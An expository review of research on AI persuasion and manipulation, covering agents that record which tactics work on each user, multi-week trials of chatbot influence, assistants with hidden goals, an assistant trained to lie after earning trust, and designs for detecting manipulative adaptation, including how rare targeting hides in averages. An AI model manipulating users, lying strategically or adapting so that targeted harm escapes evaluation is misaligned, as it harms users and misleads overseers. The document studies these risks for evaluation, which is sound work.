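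Persuasion has no effect on faulty tests, so the programming results are only indirect evidence about influence on people. They do show that a model can learn to exploit its feedback within a single task, without retraining.

### Agents that record what works

Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) studied agents whose memory held past actions and the ratings those actions received. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tested seven models on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated a kind of action that had been rated highly, even though it now went against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. No model made any of these errors without the memories.

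The researchers had written those memories to be misleading, but they also let a customer-service agent build up its own over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved well for about the first 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and after that single success it began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. An agent that learns from one person will always have few examples to learn from, so it may adopt a tactic that only seemed to work.

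*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent designed to keep such records. It handles yearly car insurance renewals for 60 invented customers over a decade. For each customer, it records past sessions, the customer's receptiveness, the concessions made, and which persuasion strategies succeeded. A separate library stores explanations of why particular replies worked on that customer. To build this library, the system generates three possible replies at each turn, and a referee scores them and saves the best. In the notation used above, the prompt becomes [M_u ∥ E_u ∥ q], where E_u is the library of lessons about persuading user u.

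The invented conversations came from a sales agent that also learned without retraining. Its language model stayed fixed, but for each customer the software kept a small table of weights, W(s, s′), for following strategy s with strategy s′. A model then rated how well each strategy suited the moment, giving a multiplier m(s′), and the chance of choosing s′ was proportional to W(s, s′) × m(s′). If an emotional appeal and a logical one had equal weights but multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, the agent would be three times as likely to choose the emotional one. After each exchange, the software adjusted the relevant weight up or down by at most 0.005, based on a quality score for the recent conversation.

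Most of the strategies are acceptable on their own, such as giving facts or citing the insurer's reliability. But the system saves whatever the referee rates as effective, which is very close to what Klenk means by indifference to a person's reasons. The prompt also contains a written prediction of what will work on this customer and why, which supplies much of the evidence of foresight that Ashton's test for intention requires. An agent that uses such a record to repeat a guilt trip can reasonably be called manipulative.

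The negotiating agents in *EvoEmo* (2025) also adapt their emotional tone. A search found the prompts and emotional cues that brought out sales phrases the model could already produce, such as "limited time offer". The agents decided when to apply pressure based on their reading of the buyer's mood.

It is unclear how well this would work on real customers. Kirti and colleagues report ratings for persuasive appeal of 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 with two different models, but their customers were simulated. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that real buyers resisted 18.9% of attempts to close a sale, while simulated buyers resisted 10.7%. An agent that learned in simulation would therefore overestimate how well pressure works. Experience with real people could teach it to be gentler with most of them, but its separate record for each customer could still identify the few on whom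 pressure works.

The same mechanism could serve the user. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes assistants that learn how a person responds to different kinds of help, but choose only actions that meet conditions of consent, safety, reversibility and user control, and don't count engagement as success. In its example, an older adult misses a dose of medicine, perhaps because they forgot, had side effects or chose not to take it. An agent that recorded only whether the person took the next dose would learn to push harder in all three cases.

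## How far do AI systems shift people's views and behaviour over days and weeks?

The insurance agent that recorded what persuaded each customer was tested only on simulated customers. Real people get bored, change the subject and ask friends for a second opinion. Researchers can seldom tell from logs of real conversations, such as those from Claude, what a user would have thought without the chatbot. Randomised trials can estimate this. Four research teams have run trials lasting between five days and eight weeks, with about 7,500 people in total.

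In trials lasting days or weeks, people's views and behaviour mostly changed only slightly. People became more attached to some chatbots and slightly more inclined to ask them for advice, but their opinions barely changed after eight weeks of covert political argument from a chatbot. But none of these chatbots learned from people's reactions which tactics worked, so the trials measured the influence of fixed behaviour. Other experiments tested systems that had learned to steer people, but only in a single session.

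Some of these results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would typically move someone from the middle of a group to above about 58% of its members.

### Repeated exposure and personalisation

People may warm to a chatbot that remembers them because of its memory or simply because they have spent time with it. Akbulut and colleagues designed their five-day trial with 992 people to separate these two causes. One group used a model that had a running summary of their earlier sessions, another used a model that had no information about them, and a third used a model that had a profile based on a long survey about their personality, hobbies and recent life events.

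Most of the changes happened in all three groups at about the same rate. With each session, people rated their closeness to the model 0.15 points higher, and its competence and usefulness each 0.14 points higher. They also reported deeper conversations and more willingness to take its advice. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with chatbots or look to them for friendship. Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the model.

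Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. But every group talked to a chatbot, so some of these changes could instead have come from answering the same questions five days in a row. The results also exclude the roughly one in ten people who dropped out after the first session, who may have liked the model less.

Personalisation did affect a few outcomes. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster when the model remembered earlier sessions, yet these people didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. They may have been revealing more without noticing. In a task at the end, they also accepted slightly more of the model's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers didn't correct these exploratory results for the number of comparisons they made, so some could be due to chance.

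After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the others to follow the model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know too much can put people off. That might explain the reaction to the model given survey profiles, but the other personalised model had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions on how to personalise are a more likely cause.

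After five days, people who had used the model with memory or the model without any personal information were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. People whose model had a survey profile showed no such decline. The researchers speculate that a model with a profile feels more like a machine, and so replaces human advisers less easily, while a model with memory of earlier conversations feels more like a person. But the decline also appeared among people whose model had no personal information, so humanlike memory can't be the whole explanation.

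Memory also had little effect in a longer, four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. People noticed when a model could draw on earlier chats, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for a model that couldn't. But memory made no difference to how engaging or helpful they found the model, or to their wellbeing, and it moved their view of the model from tool towards friend by only 3 points out of 100.

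The two trials suggest that remembering facts about someone doesn't give a chatbot much extra influence. They are weaker evidence about an agent that uses its memory to pursue a goal. Akbulut and colleagues' model had no hidden aim, and when it sometimes made conversations more emotional in a pilot, the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this.

### Friendliness, flattery and attachment

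Kirk and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a chatbot behaves like a friend. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour such as joking, expressing feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They then added λ times this pattern to the model's normal activity. A positive λ made the model friendlier and a negative one made it more distant, so the researchers could control how friendly it was by changing λ.

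Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions, with λ between −1 and 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the distant ones had risen.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with a friendly version reported an average of 6 points more sadness when their conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month. Their interest in seeking AI companionship also rose by 5.8 points relative to people with a distant version. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no clear effect on this interest a month later.

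Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. In the four-week trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a friendly version instead of a distant one would lead to one more person showing this pattern. Friendly versions briefly lifted people's mood but didn't improve their emotional or social health over the month. The increase in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to see something end.

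Engagement and attachment peaked at moderate friendliness, about λ = 0.5, while the friendliest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model was as friendly as their own model at λ = 0.28. A company training such a model for engagement would therefore have reason to make it friendlier, up to about λ = 0.5.

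A chatbot that always takes someone's side may change how they see other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot.

Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about their own lives. The topics were chosen to bring up bad decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that a chatbot could do some harm by agreeing. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory between conversations.

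Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants each week whether they would rather take a personal problem to their chatbot or to someone close to them. People still preferred friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Participants using the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Each difference was about 0.2 standard deviations.

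The sycophantic chatbot seems to have changed what people compared their friends with, though it didn't reduce the time they spent with others. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the difference was only 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction, but the analysis can't prove that it caused the fall.

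Ruth's fitness coach kept her away from her running club, whereas these participants still saw their friends but enjoyed it a little less. That might be an early stage of the same process or might go no further, and three weeks is too short to tell. The effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties, so the problem isn't confined to lonely people.

The trials found opposite trends in how understood people felt over time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, that feeling grew over three weeks, even though the chatbots had no memory. A similar measure fell over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and it fell faster with the friendlier versions. The trials used different models and questions, and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed politics instead of their own lives. Until someone repeats both measures with the same chatbot, it isn't safe to assume that attachment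 always deepens or always wears off.

These results also matter for how companies collect feedback, because ratings from a first conversation would have overstated how much people went on enjoying a friendly chatbot. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three styles briefly, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who trained a model on such choices would be rewarding it for making people feel understood.

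### Eight weeks of covert argument

Friendliness and agreement can affect people without anyone intending it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested deliberate influence. They built a full chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

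- 1,422 people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone;
- 1,106 used an unmodified chatbot;
- 632 used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money. The covert chatbot had to wait until the topic fit the conversation, then add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. The table compares its effect with that of the open conversation. All shifts are towards the side the chatbot argued for.

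| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument in a conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

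The covert chatbot had few chances to argue for or against basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks, just a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers gave every group an economics news story and suggested topics about money. Even then, 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Those assigned to hear arguments for basic income had an average of three conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear arguments against it.

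Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Being assigned to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard its argument by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only the people it reached, its effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered few, but the chatbot didn't change their views by a larger amount.

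Timing probably exaggerates the contrast between the open and covert effects. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, but that comparison is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group. The researchers cancelled a planned four-week follow-up survey after seeing how small the covert effect was, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect would have lasted.

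Although the covert chatbot's arguments were brief and infrequent, its users rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the trial, perhaps because the researchers paid them $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The researchers also kept the chatbot's instruction fixed once the covert phase began. Before the trial, they had used a program to improve its wording. The program scored each version on how often and how naturally the chatbot raised basic income, and on whether it did so equally often for both sides, but not on whether anyone changed their mind. If an argument bored someone in the first week, the system didn't use that reaction to choose a better one in the second.

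Velez and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions covertly by adding a few lines to a chatbot's instructions. Their result is less reassuring about an AI fitness coach. A general chatbot has to wait for a user to mention the economy, but a coach talks about exercise every day, so it could praise solo training in nearly every conversation and learn which kind of praise worked.

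### Does tailoring make persuasion stronger?

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing someone makes it easier to persuade them, an assumption behind many worries about adaptive agents. Sandra Matz and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having ChatGPT match messages about consumer products, politics and health to people's personality or political outlook. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, people found the matched messages significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and the tailoring also affected how much they were willing to pay or donate.

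Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, found a much smaller advantage from tailoring. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, models argued for positions on 707 political issues. An untailored conversation moved people's views by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers tried tailoring conversations by adding the person's initial view and reasons to the model's instructions, by training the model on data about people's backgrounds and opinions, and by using the same kind of data to select its replies. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no more than one point with any method.

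Instructing the model to offer facts and evidence worked much better, adding 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, though not always more accurate. If people respond to the same arguments in similar ways, a model gains little by choosing a different argument for each person.

The two sets of results may be less contradictory than they look. Matz and colleagues studied written messages. In a conversation, even a model with no profile can adapt by answering the user's objections, so a profile has less to add. The outcomes also differed, and people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. A personality profile might also matter more when people are choosing a product, where taste counts for a lot, than when they are judging a tax policy.

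Hackenburg and colleagues also had enough participants to measure an effect of less than half a point. Small experiments tend to detect only large effects and can overstate them, so the Hackenburg estimate is the better one for political conversations. It may not hold for advertising, and neither team gave a model months to discover what works on one person. A profile written in advance may miss what an agent could learn by trying different approaches, such as that a particular user always gives in after the second reminder.

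### Hidden goals and learned tactics

An assistant that people trust to help them can lead them into bad choices without much psychological sophistication. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unsuitable product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant, then rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant, a second had an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had an assistant with the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation techniques.

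In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. For the neutral assistant, the paper's results section gives 28.3%, but its abstract gives 35.8%. In the emotional decisions, people switched in about 42% of cases with the manipulative assistants and 12.8% with the neutral one. The list of techniques made almost no difference to how often people switched.

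When the assistant had the list, it used pleasant techniques more often than unpleasant ones. In the emotional decisions, it used pleasure induction in 45.8% of its replies and guilt trips in 5.1%. Most people considered the manipulative assistants helpful, though in the financial decisions 13.2% of one assistant's users and 28.9% of the other's mentioned a possible hidden motive without being asked. Nobody's money or relationships were at risk, so people may have followed the advice more readily than they would have in real life.

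Sabour and colleagues gave their assistants goals in written instructions, but other researchers have trained systems to work out for themselves how to steer people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan first trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices in simple computer tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this network, and tested the adversary on real people.

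In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might give a reward. The adversary decided when each square would give one, and tried to make people favour a target square. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both squares, but it could place the other square's rewards at moments when the person was unlikely to choose that square. People picked the target about 70% of the time. In another task, the adversary arranged a sequence of symbols so that people made more mistakes.

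In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) trained an AI assistant to mislead groups. Twenty-five teams, each made up of three students and the assistant, answered 25 trivia questions. After each question, every student divided influence points among the four team members, and the team scored the points given to members who were right. For the first ten questions, the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score and could lie to do so.

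To decide when to lie, the assistant used a model of how trust changes. In one version, if people had seen the assistant answer correctly n_s times and incorrectly n_f times, their expected trust, before the researchers adjusted it for their trust in teammates, was

(1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f),

where w_s and w_f determine how strongly people react to success and failure. Suppose both are 1 and the assistant has been right eight times out of ten. Its trust is 9/12, or 75%. One wrong answer would lower this to 69%, while a right one would raise it to 77%. A lie can therefore cost the team points now, but leaves the assistant with less influence later. By planning over several questions, it could use honest answers to earn trust for a more damaging lie.

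When it lied, the assistant backed the wrong answer of whichever teammate had been most accurate so far. Another version planned five questions ahead and used a neural network in place of the formula to predict people's trust more accurately. Both versions harmed the teams, and the neural network version posed the greater risk. The students had some defence because they gave the assistant less influence as they saw it fail more often, but the assistant took that reaction into account in its planning.

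Learning from past conversations can also make AI systems more persuasive about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points for two open models, from a baseline of 7.3. The gain averaged only 0.63 points for commercial models, which had already been extensively trained.

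This is close to rewarding a model for changing its users, and it worked on real people. The share of the open models' claims rated accurate also fell by 2.22 percentage points. But the system seems to have gained much of its advantage by supplying more information rather than by finding individual weaknesses, and each person used it only briefly.

### What happens when learning continues for months?

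People also respond to AI persuasion when it costs them money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. In the team's other experiments, AI's advantage over skilled people seems to have come from how quickly it provided information and how much it provided. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The purpose of these conversations was openly stated, so they don't show how people would respond to an AI with a hidden purpose over several months.

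At least one trial, the 24-week text-message programme for people with diabetes and depression, combined a learning algorithm, long duration and real consequences. But the algorithm only chose among messages that people had written in advance, and its reward was something the participants wanted.

None of these experiments tested a language model that writes its own messages, learns from each person's reactions for months, and earns reward for something that can conflict with that person's interests. Nor did any of them put such an agent in charge of anything as important to someone as their friendships, health or savings.

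We can't predict the effect of an agent that adapts to its user just by adding up the existing results, but some give reason to expect a larger effect than the long trials found. Choosing replies by their past effect on people's views made open models about a third more persuasive, and between 36% and 42% of the effect of one political conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If an agent could add to an earlier effect before it faded, small shifts might accumulate.

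Other results suggest that more contact with an AI system doesn't always give it more influence. The appeal of a friendly chatbot wore off, more frequent covert arguments didn't change more minds, and students trusted a deceptive assistant less as its mistakes mounted. An agent learning from one person would also have few reactions to learn from. Ruth's coach would have to overcome these obstacles to draw her away from her club, but it would have ten months to try.

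## How would an evaluation detect manipulative adaptation?

Before selling an AI fitness coach to users like Ruth, its maker would want to know whether the coach manipulates people. A careful study by Google DeepMind measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much it changed people's minds, but the model could not learn from the people it talked to. Several other study designs could detect whether a model learns to manipulate its users. Researchers have tried most of them, usually one at a time and often on simulated users.

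### Process and outcome, propensity and efficacy

Manipulation can wrong someone even when it fails. If the coach tells a user that quitting would let everyone down, and she quits anyway, it has still tried to get around her judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this kind of harm "process harm". "Outcome harm" occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person, as when she pays for a subscription she doesn't want.

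A tester can estimate process harm by measuring propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and outcome harm by measuring efficacy, which is how far the model's influence changes people's beliefs or behaviour. Both measures are rough. A tester who counts guilt trips will miss a coach that manipulates only through the timing of its messages. Efficacy doesn't distinguish someone honestly persuaded by a good argument from someone who gives in to guilt.

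The EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also test for process harm, because before release they can observe a model's behavior more reliably than they can predict its effects on users. Propensity is also easier to measure, since measuring it requires only the model's replies. If propensity predicted efficacy, developers could avoid most experiments on people.

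### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. They ran three experiments in each country, one each on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The cards and the chats all favoured one side. In the non-explicit steering group, Gemini had a hidden goal of promoting that side and instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the explicit steering group, it also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

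The researchers then gave people a chance to act on their views. In the policy experiments, people discussed topics such as facial recognition or farm subsidies, and could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects, and could spend their bonus on a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

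The table gives percentages calculated from the study's raw counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the one promoted.

| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
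| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: spent money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had the most influence in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the fund it promoted, 49% in the explicit steering group moved at least half of their remaining money into it, compared with 42% in the non-explicit group and 17% of those who read cards. The study reports such results as odds ratios. The odds of moving that much were 316 to 328 with explicit steering and 99 to 489 with cards, a ratio of 4.76.

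On health, Gemini was sometimes less persuasive than the cards. Of the people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement, 50% moved much further towards it after non-explicit steering, and 58% did after reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were unusually convincing because they looked like customer reviews. People also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training kept it close to the facts in its instructions. A developer could therefore make the same model look more or less dangerous by changing what it is compared with.

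Results from one country were also a poor guide to results in another. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false urgency, social pressure and appeals to fear or guilt. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to use them (explicit steering), compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Despite this difference, no more people changed sides than chance could explain.

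Explicit steering did increase a few of the effects in finance and health, so propensity and efficacy may sometimes rise together, but the study concludes that one doesn't consistently predict the other. Some tactics seemed to backfire. People were less likely to change their views in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeal didn't cause the failure to persuade.

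More than 91% of Gemini's replies under non-explicit steering contained none of the eight tactics, so ordinary argument probably produced much of its effect. The study had no group in which Gemini openly argued for a side using only honest reasons, so it could not measure how much the manipulation added.

### Why one conversation can't show adaptation

The researchers instructed Gemini to pursue its goal, and nothing it learned from one participant affected how it treated the next. The experiments therefore show what a model can do with a hidden goal, but not whether training on users' reactions would lead it to act as if it had one.

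A transcript of a guilt trip has the same limitation, because it doesn't show where the coach got the habit. A long conversation can show an agent changing its approach as it goes, but it can't reveal habits that came from earlier conversations or other users. To find those, a tester has to send the same message under different conditions. If q is the message and h₁ and h₂ are two histories, the tester can estimate

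D = P(harmful reply | q, h₁) − P(harmful reply | q, h₂).

In h₁, the user might have come back after the coach sounded disappointed, while in h₂ the same tactic failed. A large D would suggest that the coach is repeating what worked. The tester would need to send each message many times, because a language model's replies vary.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen describes five ways to test for influence. From simplest to most demanding, evaluators can check whether a model refuses to manipulate, run long conversations with simulated users, have experts try to provoke bad behaviour, study real conversations, or run randomised trials. The first two are the most common, but they mainly examine the model. Gausen argues that influence also depends on who the user is, how they use the product and how long the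 relationship lasts.

### How a rare target disappears into the average

Suppose the coach targets 2% of its users, the smallest share that Williams and Carroll tried in their simulated therapy setting. If 90% of targeted users receive harmful replies and nobody else does, the rate across all users is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 1.8%. A company that approved any version with a rate below 2% would release this version.

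Testing more people helps, but the numbers rise quickly as the targeted group gets smaller. If a fraction p of users is targeted and a tester picks n users at random, the chance of including at least one targeted user is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

This gives 149 users if the coach targets 2% of people, and 2,995 if it targets 0.1%. In this example, one targeted user in ten gets a harmless reply, so a tester needs slightly more users, 165 and 3,328 respectively, for a 95% chance of seeing harm. Even then, a single harmful reply among 3,328 would look like an accident.

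A tester who knew whom the coach was targeting would need far fewer test users. Two users of the targeted kind would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, since the chance that both get harmless replies is 0.1 × 0.1. It is therefore usually better to look for such users than to test a larger random group.

### Designs that could detect adaptation

No single test covers every way in which an agent can adapt. The table lists six designs and what each could detect.

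| Design | Adaptation through memory | Adaptation through retraining | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched users | Yes, with realistic notes | Yes, with the right clues | No |
| Inputs from training | Partly | Yes | No |
| Memory on and off | Yes | No | No |
| Versions before and after training | No | Yes | No |
| Many sessions against a no-AI group | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |
| Regret and disclosure | No | No | Partly |

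#### Matched users

A tester invents two users who send identical messages and differ only in a sign of vulnerability, such as a note that one recently divorced. If the coach treats them differently, the topic of conversation can't be the reason. Williams and Carroll's two versions of Mateo were such a pair.

The replies may differ for a good reason. A considerate coach would be gentler with someone who is grieving, so the tester has to judge which reply serves the person better. The test's main weakness is that the tester must guess which signs the model has learned to use. In one simulated experiment, the sign was a favourite colour, so a tester who varied only loneliness, age and income would have found nothing wrong with that model.

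#### Inputs from training

Williams and Carroll compare targeted harm to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An attacker usually plants a backdoor, but here ordinary training on feedback created one. Public benchmarks may lack the trigger, but the training inputs must contain it, so a developer can replay those inputs and look for groups of users who get worse replies.

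Williams and Carroll point out that only the company that trained the model can run this test. An outside evaluator would need access to the data, which for a real product would include people's private conversations. The developer also has to recognise harm, and the model that Williams and Carroll used as a judge missed much of the subtler steering.

#### Memory on and off

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how to isolate the effect of an agent's notes. In one experiment, a simulated user described a painful event, such as losing a pet or a job, and asked for kindness instead of advice. The model wrote its own note about the conversation. The researchers then opened a new session and asked the model to judge some work, such as a poem, with or without the note. The user's loss has no bearing on the quality of the work, so any change in the verdict was a mistake.

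With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Other notes made a model too critical, which a test for flattery alone would have missed. When a user had complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Claude Opus 4.7 found non-existent flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

Reading an agent's notes is not an adequate substitute for running the agent. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. The researchers rated 93% of the resulting notes as broader than the original instruction, but a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent later acted unsafely.

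A test that switches memory off can't detect habits learned in training, because it doesn't change the weights. It also works best when the right answer is the same for everyone. An AI fitness coach should change its plans when it learns that a user hates long workouts, so a tester would have to separate useful changes like that from harmful ones.

#### Versions before and after training

A developer can save a copy of the model before training on user feedback, then compare how the old and new versions answer the same messages. If the two versions differ only in the reward used in training, as in Meta's trial with heart reactions, the comparison can also show that the reward caused the change.

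This design treats the old version as the standard, so it misses any manipulation already present in that version. It can also miss gradual change if a company compares each version only with the one before. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share of harmful replies would be easy to overlook in a single release, but 50 such releases would add five points. A company that retrains often should also compare its latest model with one from several months earlier.

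#### Many sessions against a no-AI group

To measure the coach's effect on people, researchers would have to assign some of them to use it for months and others to go without it. Suppose 20% of the people with the coach leave their running clubs within six months, compared with 12% of the people without it. The coach's effect is then about eight percentage points. Without the second group, researchers might attribute all 20% to the coach.

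The DeepMind study used a different baseline, cards that argued for one side just as Gemini did. The comparison therefore showed what a conversation added to one-sided reading, not how Gemini affected people compared with seeing nothing.

Gausen calls randomised trials the gold standard for measuring influence on people, but they are slow and can miss harm to a minority. If a coach targeted a few users and raised the overall share who left their clubs from 12% to 13.8%, a trial would need about 5,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company would probably have replaced the model before the trial finished. People who dislike the coach may also drop out early, leaving mostly satisfied users in the trial.

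#### Regret and disclosure

A trial could end by telling people exactly how the coach tried to influence them and asking whether they accept it. Ruth could see a chart showing that the coach praised her more for solo sessions. The researchers could randomly choose which users see such a chart in the second month and which in the tenth. If far fewer users objected in the tenth month, the coach might have changed the standards by which they judged it, though they might also have seen more of its benefits by then.

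An explanation can also create the regret it is meant to reveal, because almost any product sounds sinister when a researcher lists its techniques. The trial could control for this by giving another group an equally detailed account of a harmless adaptation, such as shorter workouts on busy days. It still couldn't show what Ruth would have thought without the coach. Recording at sign-up which changes she would welcome would help, but people can't foresee every way they might change.

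### Simulated users and judge models

Most of these designs require thousands of conversations, so testers often use language models to play the users and to grade the replies. Akbulut and colleagues tested both real people and simulated users. With simulated users, 64.5% of Gemini's replies contained manipulative tactics under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. When Gemini was instructed only to help the simulated user decide, 1.9% of its replies contained them.

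Tests with simulated users produced the right ranking but exaggerated the rates, so they are more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for predicting how many customers it will manipulate. The simulated users also varied only in how much they knew about the topic and how strongly they resisted, so a model that had learned to exploit loneliness might never have encountered a lonely user.

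Judge models do well when the manipulation is obvious. The DeepMind judge was right about 94.8% of a set of clear examples labelled by experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with ordinary raters only 57.3% of the time. The raters may have been as responsible for this disagreement as the judge. On a small sample of these cases, experts' agreement with the judge scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while their agreement with ordinary raters scored slightly below zero. If people can't agree on which replies are manipulative, improving the judge will be of limited help.

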